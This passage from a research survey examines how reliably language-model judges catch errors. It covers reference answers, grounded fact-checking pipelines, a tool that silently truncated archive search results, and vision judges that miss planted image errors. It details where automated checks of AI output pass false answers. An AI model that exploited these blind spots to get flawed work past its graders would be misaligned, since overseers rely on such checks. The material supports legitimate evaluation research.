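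A search that returns the wrong documents could be worse for a judge than no search, while one that returns extra documents does little harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge passages retrieved for a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The share of real errors found also rose, from 61% to 76%, but only because some of the extra complaints happened to identify real errors. With the right passages, the judge found 92% of errors and made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer. When the right passages were mixed with ten irrelevant documents, it still found 87% of errors.

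A judge given the right passages does not have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also used a small entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, to build a graph linking each claim to the source sentences that bear on it. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph detected 93% of the errors, compared with 92% for Gemini, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. But on 200 pairs of summaries, it flagged 96% of the false ones and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522, because the entailment model treated the summaries' rewording of their sources as a lack of support.

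On short questions from the HaluEval dataset, a judge with no source to consult unexpectedly did worse when it saw the question as well as the answer. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.790 to 0.645, because it flagged 54% of correct answers instead of 20%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, the quality of a judge's verdict depends on whether the judge could have answered the question itself.

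### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested that dependence directly in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year lease on telephones affects a business's accounts for the year under an international accounting standard. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked every response, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. For the finance questions, the annotators were the same professionals who had written them. The researchers dropped the responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then had five of the six models judge the rest.

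The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on the questions it got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
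| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges were close to chance, even though each verdict was the majority of five runs. On the questions they had answered correctly, their agreement without a reference ranged from 0.23 to 0.61. The contrast was sharper when the judge had to choose between a right response and a wrong one. In that test, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. Giving it the expert's answer raised these to 0.92 and 0.83.

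The same judges graded the same responses far better once they had the expert's answer, which suggests that their low scores came from lacking the answer rather than from the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty was a possible explanation because the questions a model fails are harder than average, and responses to hard questions may be difficult for anyone to grade. A judge with a reference answer needs much less expertise, because it only has to compare two texts. People can benefit in the same way. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the authors checked legal answers without specialist training and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88) because they had the official answer and the relevant documents.

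These results also qualify the advice that a judge should solve the problem before it grades. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference for choosing between two responses, its agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. On the others it fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error overlap. Judges were also more likely to pass a wrong response if they had written it, especially when they had no reference or used their own. Using an expert's answer reduced this difference. A developer who uses one model as both policy and judge can therefore expect more false accepts on the questions that the model gets wrong.

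GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the study, answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. Newer models would answer more of them, leaving fewer on which they could fail as judges. Nothing in the experiment suggests that their judging would stop depending on whether they can answer the question themselves.

### Comparisons with specialists

General-purpose judges sometimes agree with specialists about as often as the specialists agree with each other. For *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture knowledge, 11 experts graded 925 written answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their consensus on 89.4% of the answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. The second figure counts an answer as a disagreement only if one expert voted "correct" and another "incorrect", which happened on 84 answers. This is good evidence that a judge can grade technical work in at least some fields.

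*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares how three language models and human examiners grade essays from the Thai bar exam. One essay reached an acceptable conclusion but never cited Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception central to the problem. One examiner gave it a 1, and the other two gave it 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three models noted the missing section in their comments but treated it as minor. Whether that was an error depends on which examiner is right.

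A single essay isn't enough to establish a false-accept rate. But the models' scores for this one were within half a point of one another, while the examiners' scores spanned seven points, so anyone who saw only the models' scores would have thought the essay was easy to grade.

Judges also tend to make the same mistakes in medicine. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with cheaper judges called decision models. It examines 92 items from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, that one decision model had judged wrongly. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. A second general-purpose judge is a poor substitute for a doctor because it is likely to miss many of the same things as the first.

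Specialists' standards are hardest to reproduce where no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

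The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most others scored near 50%, about what guessing would achieve, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would score 77%, based on comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where some other researcher had scored both proposals. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the models reliably but smaller than the gap between the models and the researchers.

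A lack of expertise does not explain the whole gap. In 18 pairs, both proposals were written for the same research question. The researchers and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs drawn from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points across the models. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated preferences by as much as 25 points. Developers could correct faults like these without teaching a model anything about safety research.

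The labels record only which project researchers preferred, and nobody knows which would have succeeded. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. In recordings of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. The benchmark shows that models are poor at predicting what these ten researchers think, but it is weaker evidence that the models would choose worse research.

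### When a reference answer helps

Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference answer restored most of a judge's accuracy, but Kumar and colleagues found that one could also severely reduce it. They gave Gemini a correct, human-written summary of a news article and asked it to grade other summaries of that article. They later repeated the test on HaluEval's short factual questions, each of which has one right answer. The table shows the judge's balanced accuracy on both tests.

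| What the judge had besides the output | News summaries | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

The results differ because the tasks differ in how many outputs are acceptable. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so a judge that relies on a reference summary will flag a true sentence if the reference leaves that fact out. Gemini did so even when it had the article. Adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. For a short factual question, an answer that differs in substance from the reference is wrong. The same is true of the finance questions, because the professionals wrote them to have unambiguous answers.

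Part of the gain on factual questions is automatic, since a right answer repeats the reference and is easy to pass. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer test, and the judge caught only slightly more with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%). Both results come from one judge and were stable over three runs, but the factual questions were an exploratory addition to the original plan.

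On the news summaries, the misleading reference led the judge to reject correct sentences. The judge also passed fewer wrong sentences with the reference and the article together (7%) than with the article alone (16%). A reference is more likely to make the judge miss an error if it contains the same error as the policy's output. This is a practical concern because models often write the references. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

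They also measured the effect of bad references by introducing errors into correct ones. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the annotators fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a corrupted one, mainly because judges rejected correct responses. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect. Occasionally a judge identified its reference as wrong and did not follow it. Agreement was nearly as high with references written by GPT-4o and approved by human annotators (0.61) as with references written by people (0.69). Experts can therefore save time by checking references instead of writing them, but the checking still requires someone who knows the subject.

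A correct reference can also cause a false accept if the judge takes the answer from the reference and attributes it to the response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) guard against this by having one model find the relevant value in the response without seeing the right answer. A program then compares that value with the answer. In their audits, checking by program and limiting what each model could see reduced the number of failed responses that received credit.

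Law exams fall between the two cases, because a problem may have one correct outcome and several sound ways to reach it. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, three judges receive the case, a single reference solution and the essay, and the grade is their median score. The judges also grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts, as a check on how they use the scale. These controls can show whether a judge distinguishes the reference solution from an irrelevant answer, but none of them is a sound solution that departs from the reference, the kind of answer on which the judge of news summaries went wrong.

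When many answers are acceptable, a list of criteria may help a judge more than a sample answer. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' scores rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the judge had a detailed rubric. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used to collect quality scores, so part of the improvement may reflect a weak starting point. Scores from human graders who used the rubric had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's scores.

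A list of requirements does not replace the source, however. On the 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge every combination of the question, the passages and a list of specific requirements. The passages accounted for the whole increase in errors found, about 32 percentage points. The requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.6 per error-free answer. Kumar and colleagues made this breakdown after a broader prediction had failed, so it needs a new test.

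## Grounded factuality checks: how they work and which errors remain

A judge that compares a long answer with a long source can easily miss one wrong detail. Most grounded checks therefore split the answer into separate claims, find or receive evidence for each, decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts.

### Checking one answer

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant that searches a historical archive for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. For the year 1920, the assistant's search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)" and listed them. The archive had 4,772 matching documents, but the tool never fetched more than 20, and its output did not mention the limit. Suppose the assistant replies: "The archive has 20 documents from 1920. The first one listed is a letter. All of them are in Polish. Poland was at war with Soviet Russia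 that year." (Everything here except the count of 20 is hypothetical.)

The first step turns the reply into claims that make sense on their own, so "that year" becomes "in 1920". The second step obtains evidence, which here is the tool's output, while other systems search for evidence. In the third step, a judge compares each claim with the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence in the tool's output | Verdict | In reality |
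|---|---|---|---|
| The archive has 20 documents from 1920 | "Found 20 document(s)" | Supported | False |
| The first document listed is a letter | The first entry is a letter | Supported | True |
| All the listed documents are in Polish | One entry is in French | Contradicted | False |
| Poland was at war with Soviet Russia in 1920 | None | Not addressed | True |

Half of the claims are supported and half are true, but only one is both. The claim about the war is true but unsupported, so whether the check should fail it depends on the assistant's task. If the task is to report what the search found, the claim doesn't belong in the reply and the check should fail it. If the task is to tell the user about 1920, failing it is a false reject.

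The last step combines the verdicts. *FActScore* (2023), which established the claim-by-claim method, gives an answer y the score

f(y) = (number of claims in y that source C supports) / (number of claims in y).

The reply about 1920 scores 2/4, or 50%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The formula doesn't require the source to be true. It also measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

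Later systems changed where the evidence came from and how much the check cost. SAFE (2024) searched the web for evidence instead of using one fixed source. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained small models on realistic factual errors written by GPT-4, and the best of them matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. Cost matters because a checker may run once for every sentence. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it. *MiniCheck* also introduced the leaderboard's dataset, LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled claims that Kumar and colleagues used to compare blind and informed judges.

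### How accurate current checkers are

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report one of the best results on LLM-AggreFact. Their company, Genstrata, sells the system they tested. The system asks two fast models about each part of a claim. It also asks a slower, general-purpose model unless both fast models find the claim supported with high confidence. A fixed formula starts at even odds and lets each answer shift the odds by a limited amount. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it.

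The system averaged 79.51% balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, which contain 29,320 test claims in all. The best published system as of 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max, had 79.45%, a difference well within the margin of error. The elaborate procedure may add little to a strong model's accuracy. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general-purpose model alone scored 79.63% after reading each claim once, and the full system scored 80.00%, not a significant difference.

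Averaged over the datasets, the system passed 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, so its false-accept rate was about 23%. The rate was much higher on some kinds of text, such as summaries of full-length news articles, where the system missed 24 of 57 unsupported claims (42%). One of its fast models missed 36. The full system did better partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time. The errors that only the full system caught were mostly single wrong details, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity, in summaries that were otherwise right.

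Few of the false accepts came with strong agreement at the first stage. The two fast models confidently accepted 5,911 claims without using the third, and 74 of those were unsupported. These were about 7% of the roughly 1,100 unsupported claims the system accepted. The system had already identified the other 93% as less certain before it accepted them.

These error rates have a large effect when one bad claim fails the whole answer. If a checker passes 81.9% of supported claims and its errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has only a 14% chance of passing. Averaging the verdicts avoids this problem, but then nine harmless claims can outweigh a serious error.

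FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind (2024) released with 860 public and 859 private examples, fails any response that contains an ungrounded claim. Its judges read the whole response along with a source document of up to 32,000 tokens. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a second version with new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested the judges on 320 human-rated responses, mainly using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies grounded and ungrounded responses. Gemini scored 65.3 out of 100 and GPT-5 65.2.

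The published rates imply that 68 of the 320 responses were ungrounded. Although both judges had the document, Gemini passed 35 of these responses (51%) and GPT-5 passed 22 (32%). GPT-5 was stricter, but it also failed 27% of the grounded responses, compared with Gemini's 17%. Both were less accurate overall than a judge that accepted everything, which would have been right 79% of the time. With only 68 ungrounded responses, each false-accept rate has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, and newer models may do better.

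The benchmark also has to guard against answers too vague to be wrong. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges", which a financial report would support. The judges therefore also check whether a response addresses the request, and a response that doesn't counts as inaccurate even if it is well grounded.

### When the judge has all the evidence

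In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They tested 293 claims, 193 from two datasets based on Wikipedia and 100 from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. A search selected up to eight passages per claim. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, then judged each claim as "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". Finally, a rule-based program changed the verdict to "not enough information" if the judge's own notes on the passages did not support it.

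In the first condition, the search covered only passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. A single search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still gave wrong results on 62 of the 228. Four were technical failures, and in two the search had left out some of the evidence. In the other 56, the judge had all the evidence the annotators considered necessary.

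The condition removed almost every other cause of error, so the result doesn't show that nine in ten errors in ordinary fact-checking come from misreading. In 33 of the 56 errors, the evidence supported or refuted the claim but the system answered "not enough information", so false accepts were a minority. The judge declined to decide in 15 of these 33 cases. For example, it did not accept that a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction refuted a claim that the film was horror. In the other 18, the judge reached a verdict but a validation rule overturned it.

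One of these was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that contradicts this and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". This prevented a false accept, although the rule could have recovered the right answer from the judge's notes. Another rule did more harm, overturning ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. It checked whether the evidence established who had said something, but it ran whenever a claim contained a word such as "declared" or "states".

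A larger model did not solve the problem in a second study by the same group. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave every judge the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. The 9B judge was right on 186 claims, but a 27B judge from the same family was right on only 156. The larger judge was slightly more reliable when it reached a decision (81% right, compared with 75%), but it did so much less often. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the prison sentences but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, and the larger one did not.

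Using extra computation for repeated readings helped a little. A majority vote of five runs of the 9B judge, with the passages in a different order each time, was right on 196 claims. The group also built a "Tribunal", in which two model roles proposed quotations for or against the claim, a program checked that the quotations existed, and an auditor model decided what each one established. The Tribunal alone was right on 164 claims because it often reached no verdict. Using the judge's verdict in those cases brought the total to 195, about the same as the vote, with a similar amount of computation. The results depended largely on the choice of auditor, while the choice of proposers made little difference.

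Part of the larger judge's disadvantage may come from the test itself. The group had developed the instructions with the 9B model, and those instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim. The larger judge followed them more literally than the annotators had applied their own standard. Strictness also caused many errors in *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer review. In 55.3% of 150 sampled errors, the judge had the right passage but rejected the claim over a minor detail. Judges of the FACTS responses and the news summaries instead missed many errors. Those texts were mostly right, which makes a single wrong detail easier to miss than in a single claim.

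*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) classifies the errors of a small checker. The checker sometimes accepted claims because they shared words with the document, overlooked a negation or a date, or failed to combine facts from different sentences. It also gave justifications that the document did not contain.

### Claims from real answers

Many fact-checking datasets use claims that people wrote for the purpose or took from the news. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces JSFactCheckBench, built from chatbots' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators labelled 1,913 claims using pages from approved websites and marked whether each claim directly answered the question. When asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, one chatbot falsely replied that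 it normally costs money. That error matters more than a mistake in a side remark, but an unweighted score counts both equally.

All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 67.0% of the direct claims correctly and 77.0% of the supplementary ones. The two groups had almost identical label distributions, so label imbalance doesn't explain the gap.

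Showing a judge the whole answer can undo some of the benefit of splitting it into claims. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and answer to the evidence, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4, an open model, judged supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though they had instructed it to use the answer only to resolve references such as pronouns. All four open models lost accuracy with this added context, while the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, were much less affected. The effect resembles response anchoring with images.

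### When the search misses the evidence

On the same benchmark, the six models did better when they were given only the relevant passage. Their macro-F1 scores were then between 0.69 and 0.77, compared with 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find the passage among extracts from up to ten pages. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost accuracy when they had to read a long extract instead of a passage, but almost no more when they also had to choose among pages. The open models had more trouble choosing among pages.

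In the second condition of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues made the search difficult. They kept the same claims, judge and limit of eight passages, but the system had to search 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, the archived web pages collected for each claim. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one Wikipedia dataset, from 74% to 57% on the other, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The system made 90 errors on claims that had evidence. The judge had all the reference evidence in only 20 of these, while in 68 some of it was missing from the collection, the search results or the final selection. The AVeriTeC part of this count is approximate because it records whether the search reached the pages annotators had cited, and another page might have been just as useful.

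When the system searched all of Wikipedia, nearly all the lost accuracy came from claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The system had been right on 49 of these 65 claims when it searched only the annotated passages, often because those passages contained nothing on the subject. With all of Wikipedia available, it was right on 14, and in 48 of its 51 errors it called the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the new passages justified these verdicts, so some of the annotators' labels may be wrong. But the pattern suggests that a related page can lead a judge to give a verdict without enough evidence.

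Letting a model search for longer did not fix this. An agent that chose its own searches used about nine model calls per claim, while a single search used one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the single search, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, likewise reports that leading models performed poorly even with web search, and that carefully selected evidence helped them more.

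### When the source is silent, incomplete or wrong

Some claims have no usable source. The annotators of JSFactCheckBench could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims, although almost every claim had candidate pages. Judges should label such claims "not enough information", but they don't always do so. In their study of roles and model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The 9B judge still gave a different verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the 27B judge did so on 21. Of the 9B judge's 43 verdicts, 27 matched the reference label, so not all were mistakes. The model may have learned the answer in training, or a passage may have been relevant by chance.

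Requiring a quotation did not prevent the problem. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers in the Tribunal quoted this passage as evidence against the claim. The program confirmed that the quotation was real and the 9B auditor accepted it, so the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

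A source can also be relevant but misleading, like the list of 20 documents from 1920. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on three kinds of misleading tool output: a search that covered less than it implied, a list that left out most results, and an estimated page number presented as exact. Three verifier models judged whether the output supported each answer. They accepted all 30, and each acceptance was a confident undetected error. When Jeffries rewrote the output to state its limits, the same models rejected all 30.

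The output did support the answers, so the verifiers were not careless. Jeffries tested whether a different question would help, using 46 false answers that AI assistants had actually written. Verifiers with only the tool's output accepted the answers 96% of the time when asked whether they were supported, and 98% of the time when asked whether they were correct. With the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. Changing the question helped only when the verifiers had those facts. These results come from one archive and a small set of selected answers, but any source that doesn't state its own limits could mislead a judge in the same way.

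A judge's own knowledge offers some protection when the source is wrong. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) reports results for a method that weighs evidence against the model's prior beliefs. With this method, GPT-4o-mini was 67.1% accurate when the evidence was correct and 55.4% accurate when it was incorrect. Prior knowledge would help much less with a private archive, because the model has none about its contents.

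Grounding makes up for missing evidence only to the extent that the source is complete and correct. Better judges can reduce misreading, and better searches can find more passages, but if the source is incomplete, the judge still lacks evidence even though the check looks successful. Jeffries addressed this by correcting the tool's output so that it began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents".

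## Experiments on judges that misread or ignore the image

Judges can miss a wrong detail even when they have the right document or image. To measure how often this happens with images, researchers take a correct response about an image, change only one visual claim, and see whether the judge's score falls. For example, one correct response described three strawberries on a tablecloth, and the faulty copy described three raspberries. Both versions read equally well, so a judge has to look at the photograph to tell which is right.

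Ordinary pairs of responses make a weaker test. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, point out that the response that gets the image right is usually also the more fluent one, so a judge can pick it without using the image. Planting an error removes this shortcut because the two responses differ only in the claim the researchers changed. However, it also makes the test somewhat less realistic, since the mistakes models make on their own may be easier or harder to notice.

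### Which planted errors judges miss

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) made the strawberry example and more than 4,000 others. They started from 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generators. Gemini models produced the original answers and pictures and then edited them, and human reviewers checked every edit. For the image generators, the planted error is in the picture. One prompt asked for a jacket patch reading "WILDERNESS EXPLORER", and the edited picture had "WILDLIFE" instead of "WILDERNESS". The reviewers classed 3,097 edited outputs as faulty and 992 as variants, such as paraphrases, that deserved no penalty.

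Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B judged the outputs. When a judge scored outputs one at a time, it missed an error if it gave the original and the faulty copy the same score. When it compared the two directly, it missed the error if it did not choose the original. When it graded the faulty copy with the original as a reference, it missed the error if it gave full marks.

The table shows the share of edits that had no effect on the grade, as a range across the four judges. For a good judge, this share would be near 0% for faulty edits and near 100% for harmless ones.

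| How the judge graded | Text answers, faulty | Text answers, harmless | Images, faulty | Images, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, one overall score | 32–44% | 43–50% | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| One output, several separate scores | 25–33% | 26–43% | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Two outputs compared overall | 13–23% | 13–18% | 32–36% | 20–35% |
| Two outputs compared on several qualities | 12–16% | 12–22% | 18–26% | 11–19% |
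| One output with the original as reference | 15–22% | 17–26% | 22–30% | 30–36% |

Three of the four judges missed more than half of the errors, but only when they gave a generated image a single overall score. A general grading rubric didn't help, since the worst miss rate with one was 56.3%. The worst miss rate for text answers was 47.6%. When judges scored text answers one at a time, they had the most trouble with wrong objects, colours and positions, and with errors of context such as calling a kimono a sari. In generated images, the hardest errors to catch were physical ones, such as a shadow that points towards the light.

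Khan and colleagues recommend having judges compare two outputs because judges then miss far fewer errors. But judges probably catch some of those errors by guessing. A judge shown an original and a harmless variant should call them equal, yet in overall comparisons of text answers, the judges did so at most 18% of the time. A judge that rarely calls a tie will sometimes pick the original over a flawed version by luck.

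Single scores have a similar problem, because they often change after harmless edits too. Gemini's overall score for a text answer changed after 68% of faulty edits and 57% of harmless ones. Across the four judges, the two rates differed by only 1.5 to 11 percentage points. Some of the harmless variants may have been slightly worse, since they began as attempts to plant an error. Even so, a changed score is weak evidence that a judge detected the error, and the judges probably detected fewer errors than the miss rates suggest.

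When the judges had the correct version as a reference, missing an error meant giving a faulty output full marks, so these results come closest to a count of false accepts. The judges still gave full marks to 15–22% of faulty text answers and 22–30% of faulty images.

Judges sometimes described an error in their written explanation but did not lower the score. This accounts for few of the misses. When Khan and colleagues had another model search Gemini's explanations for errors, it found only slightly more errors than the grades had reflected. Longer reasoning reduced misses when judges scored text answers one at a time but generally increased them when judges compared two outputs.

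### Errors that the judge could have seen

If a judge never mentions an error, it may have misread the image or anchored on the response. Park and colleagues used direct visual questions to tell these causes apart. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to score the correct response above the faulty copy in 30.5% of pairs, and slightly more than half of these failures were due to anchoring.

Park and colleagues also made copies with both wrong visual details and damaged reasoning. Untrained judges distinguished these from the correct responses more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was over 10 percentage points lower when only the visual details were wrong. A judge can reject a response for bad reasoning without looking at the image, so a benchmark whose bad responses have several faults will overstate how well judges check images. Responses with only visual errors are the more important test for capable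 policies, which are likely to reason well from a detail they have misread.

The two judges in this test were small models. Khan and colleagues tested four much larger judges, which still missed many errors. But they did not ask those judges the visual questions directly, so their results can't show whether anchoring accounts for as large a share of a strong judge's errors.

### Training judges to use the image

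Park and colleagues trained a judge on the same kind of altered response. Each of their 3,000 examples contains an image, a question and three responses: a correct one, a copy with wrong visual details, and a copy with both wrong visual details and damaged reasoning. The judge ranks the three responses. It receives a reward of 1 for the right order, 0 for the reverse order, and one third or two thirds for the orders in between. To receive the full reward, it has to distinguish the first two responses, which differ only in their visual details.

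After this training, Flex-Judge-VL-7B failed on 14.3% of pairs, down from 23.5%. Anchoring fell proportionally more than misreading, which would be expected if the training mainly changed how the judge used what it perceived. But the test errors resembled the training errors, so part of the improvement may come from the judge getting better at spotting planted errors.

Most of the improvement in ordinary grading did not require planted visual errors. On a benchmark of 14 kinds of visual task, the untrained judge's scores had a correlation of 0.404 with human scores. Training on 10,000 ordinary pairs of better and worse responses raised the correlation to 0.454. The same number of pairs with planted visual errors raised it to 0.458, and ranking three responses at once raised it to 0.476. The comparison did not measure how often each version of the judge missed a visual error, which is where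 training on planted errors should help most.

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, tried to prevent anchoring by making the judge work in a set order. Their judge first describes each image, then lists the claims in each response, checks them against its descriptions, and finally evaluates and scores the responses. The idea is that models pay less attention to an image as they write more text, so the judge should record what it sees at the start. Without any training, these instructions raised an open model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on comparisons of edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning, with 500 comparisons of each kind.

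They then trained the judge on about 70,000 examples, rewarding it for choosing the response that people preferred. The judge had been choosing the first response about twice as often as the second, so they added a second reward to counter this position bias. They swapped the two responses, along with the judge's notes on them, and had the judge write a new evaluation. It earned the second reward only if it still preferred the same response after the swap.

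Neither reward checks the image descriptions directly. Kumar, Feng and Tang acknowledge that a judge could write descriptions that fit together without depending on the image, though they think this would be difficult. The fixed order also leaves some room for anchoring, since the judge already has both responses when it describes the images. Park and colleagues' reward targets visual errors more directly, but the two studies used different tests, so their results don't show which method makes a judge better at catching those errors.

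Kumar, Feng and Tang tested their judge, MJ1, on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 comparisons covering generated images, edited images, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. In March 2026 MJ1 scored 77.0%, up from 58.5% for the model they started with. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3% and GPT-5 72.2%. MJ1's lead over Gemini is too small to establish which is better overall, and Gemini was ahead on visual reasoning, 79.5% to 76.4%. Khanbayov and Kurban report that people score over 90%, which puts MJ1 at least 13 percentage points behind. Models released after March 2026 may have narrowed that gap. The benchmark measures agreement with human preferences, not how many of the judges' errors came from misreading an image.

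### When a judge that looks appears to ignore the image

Another way to test a judge is to edit the image instead of the response. If a bar in a chart stands at 40 and a response says 60, the judge should fail the response. If a researcher then redraws the bar at 60, the response becomes correct and the judge should pass it. An unchanged verdict suggests, but does not prove, that the judge is ignoring the image.

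Khanbayov and Kurban argue that this conclusion can be wrong. They define a grounding score:

grounding score = P(verdict changes when an edit reverses the right answer) − P(verdict changes when the image is only re-encoded).

The second term removes changes that are unrelated to the image's content. A judge that always ignores the image scores 0, and one whose verdict always follows the evidence scores 1. But a judge that reads the original chart correctly can also score 0 if it fails to detect the redrawn bar, or if it detects the bar but gives more weight to its prior expectations.

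Khanbayov and Kurban's second score, the detection rate, is the share of cases in which the judge, shown the original image, scores a correct response above a copy with one wrong visual claim planted in it. A judge that can't use the image would do no better than guessing, so a rate clearly above one half means that the judge is using the image. Under their assumptions, the grounding score can exceed the detection rate only if the edit makes the detail easier to read than it was in the original.

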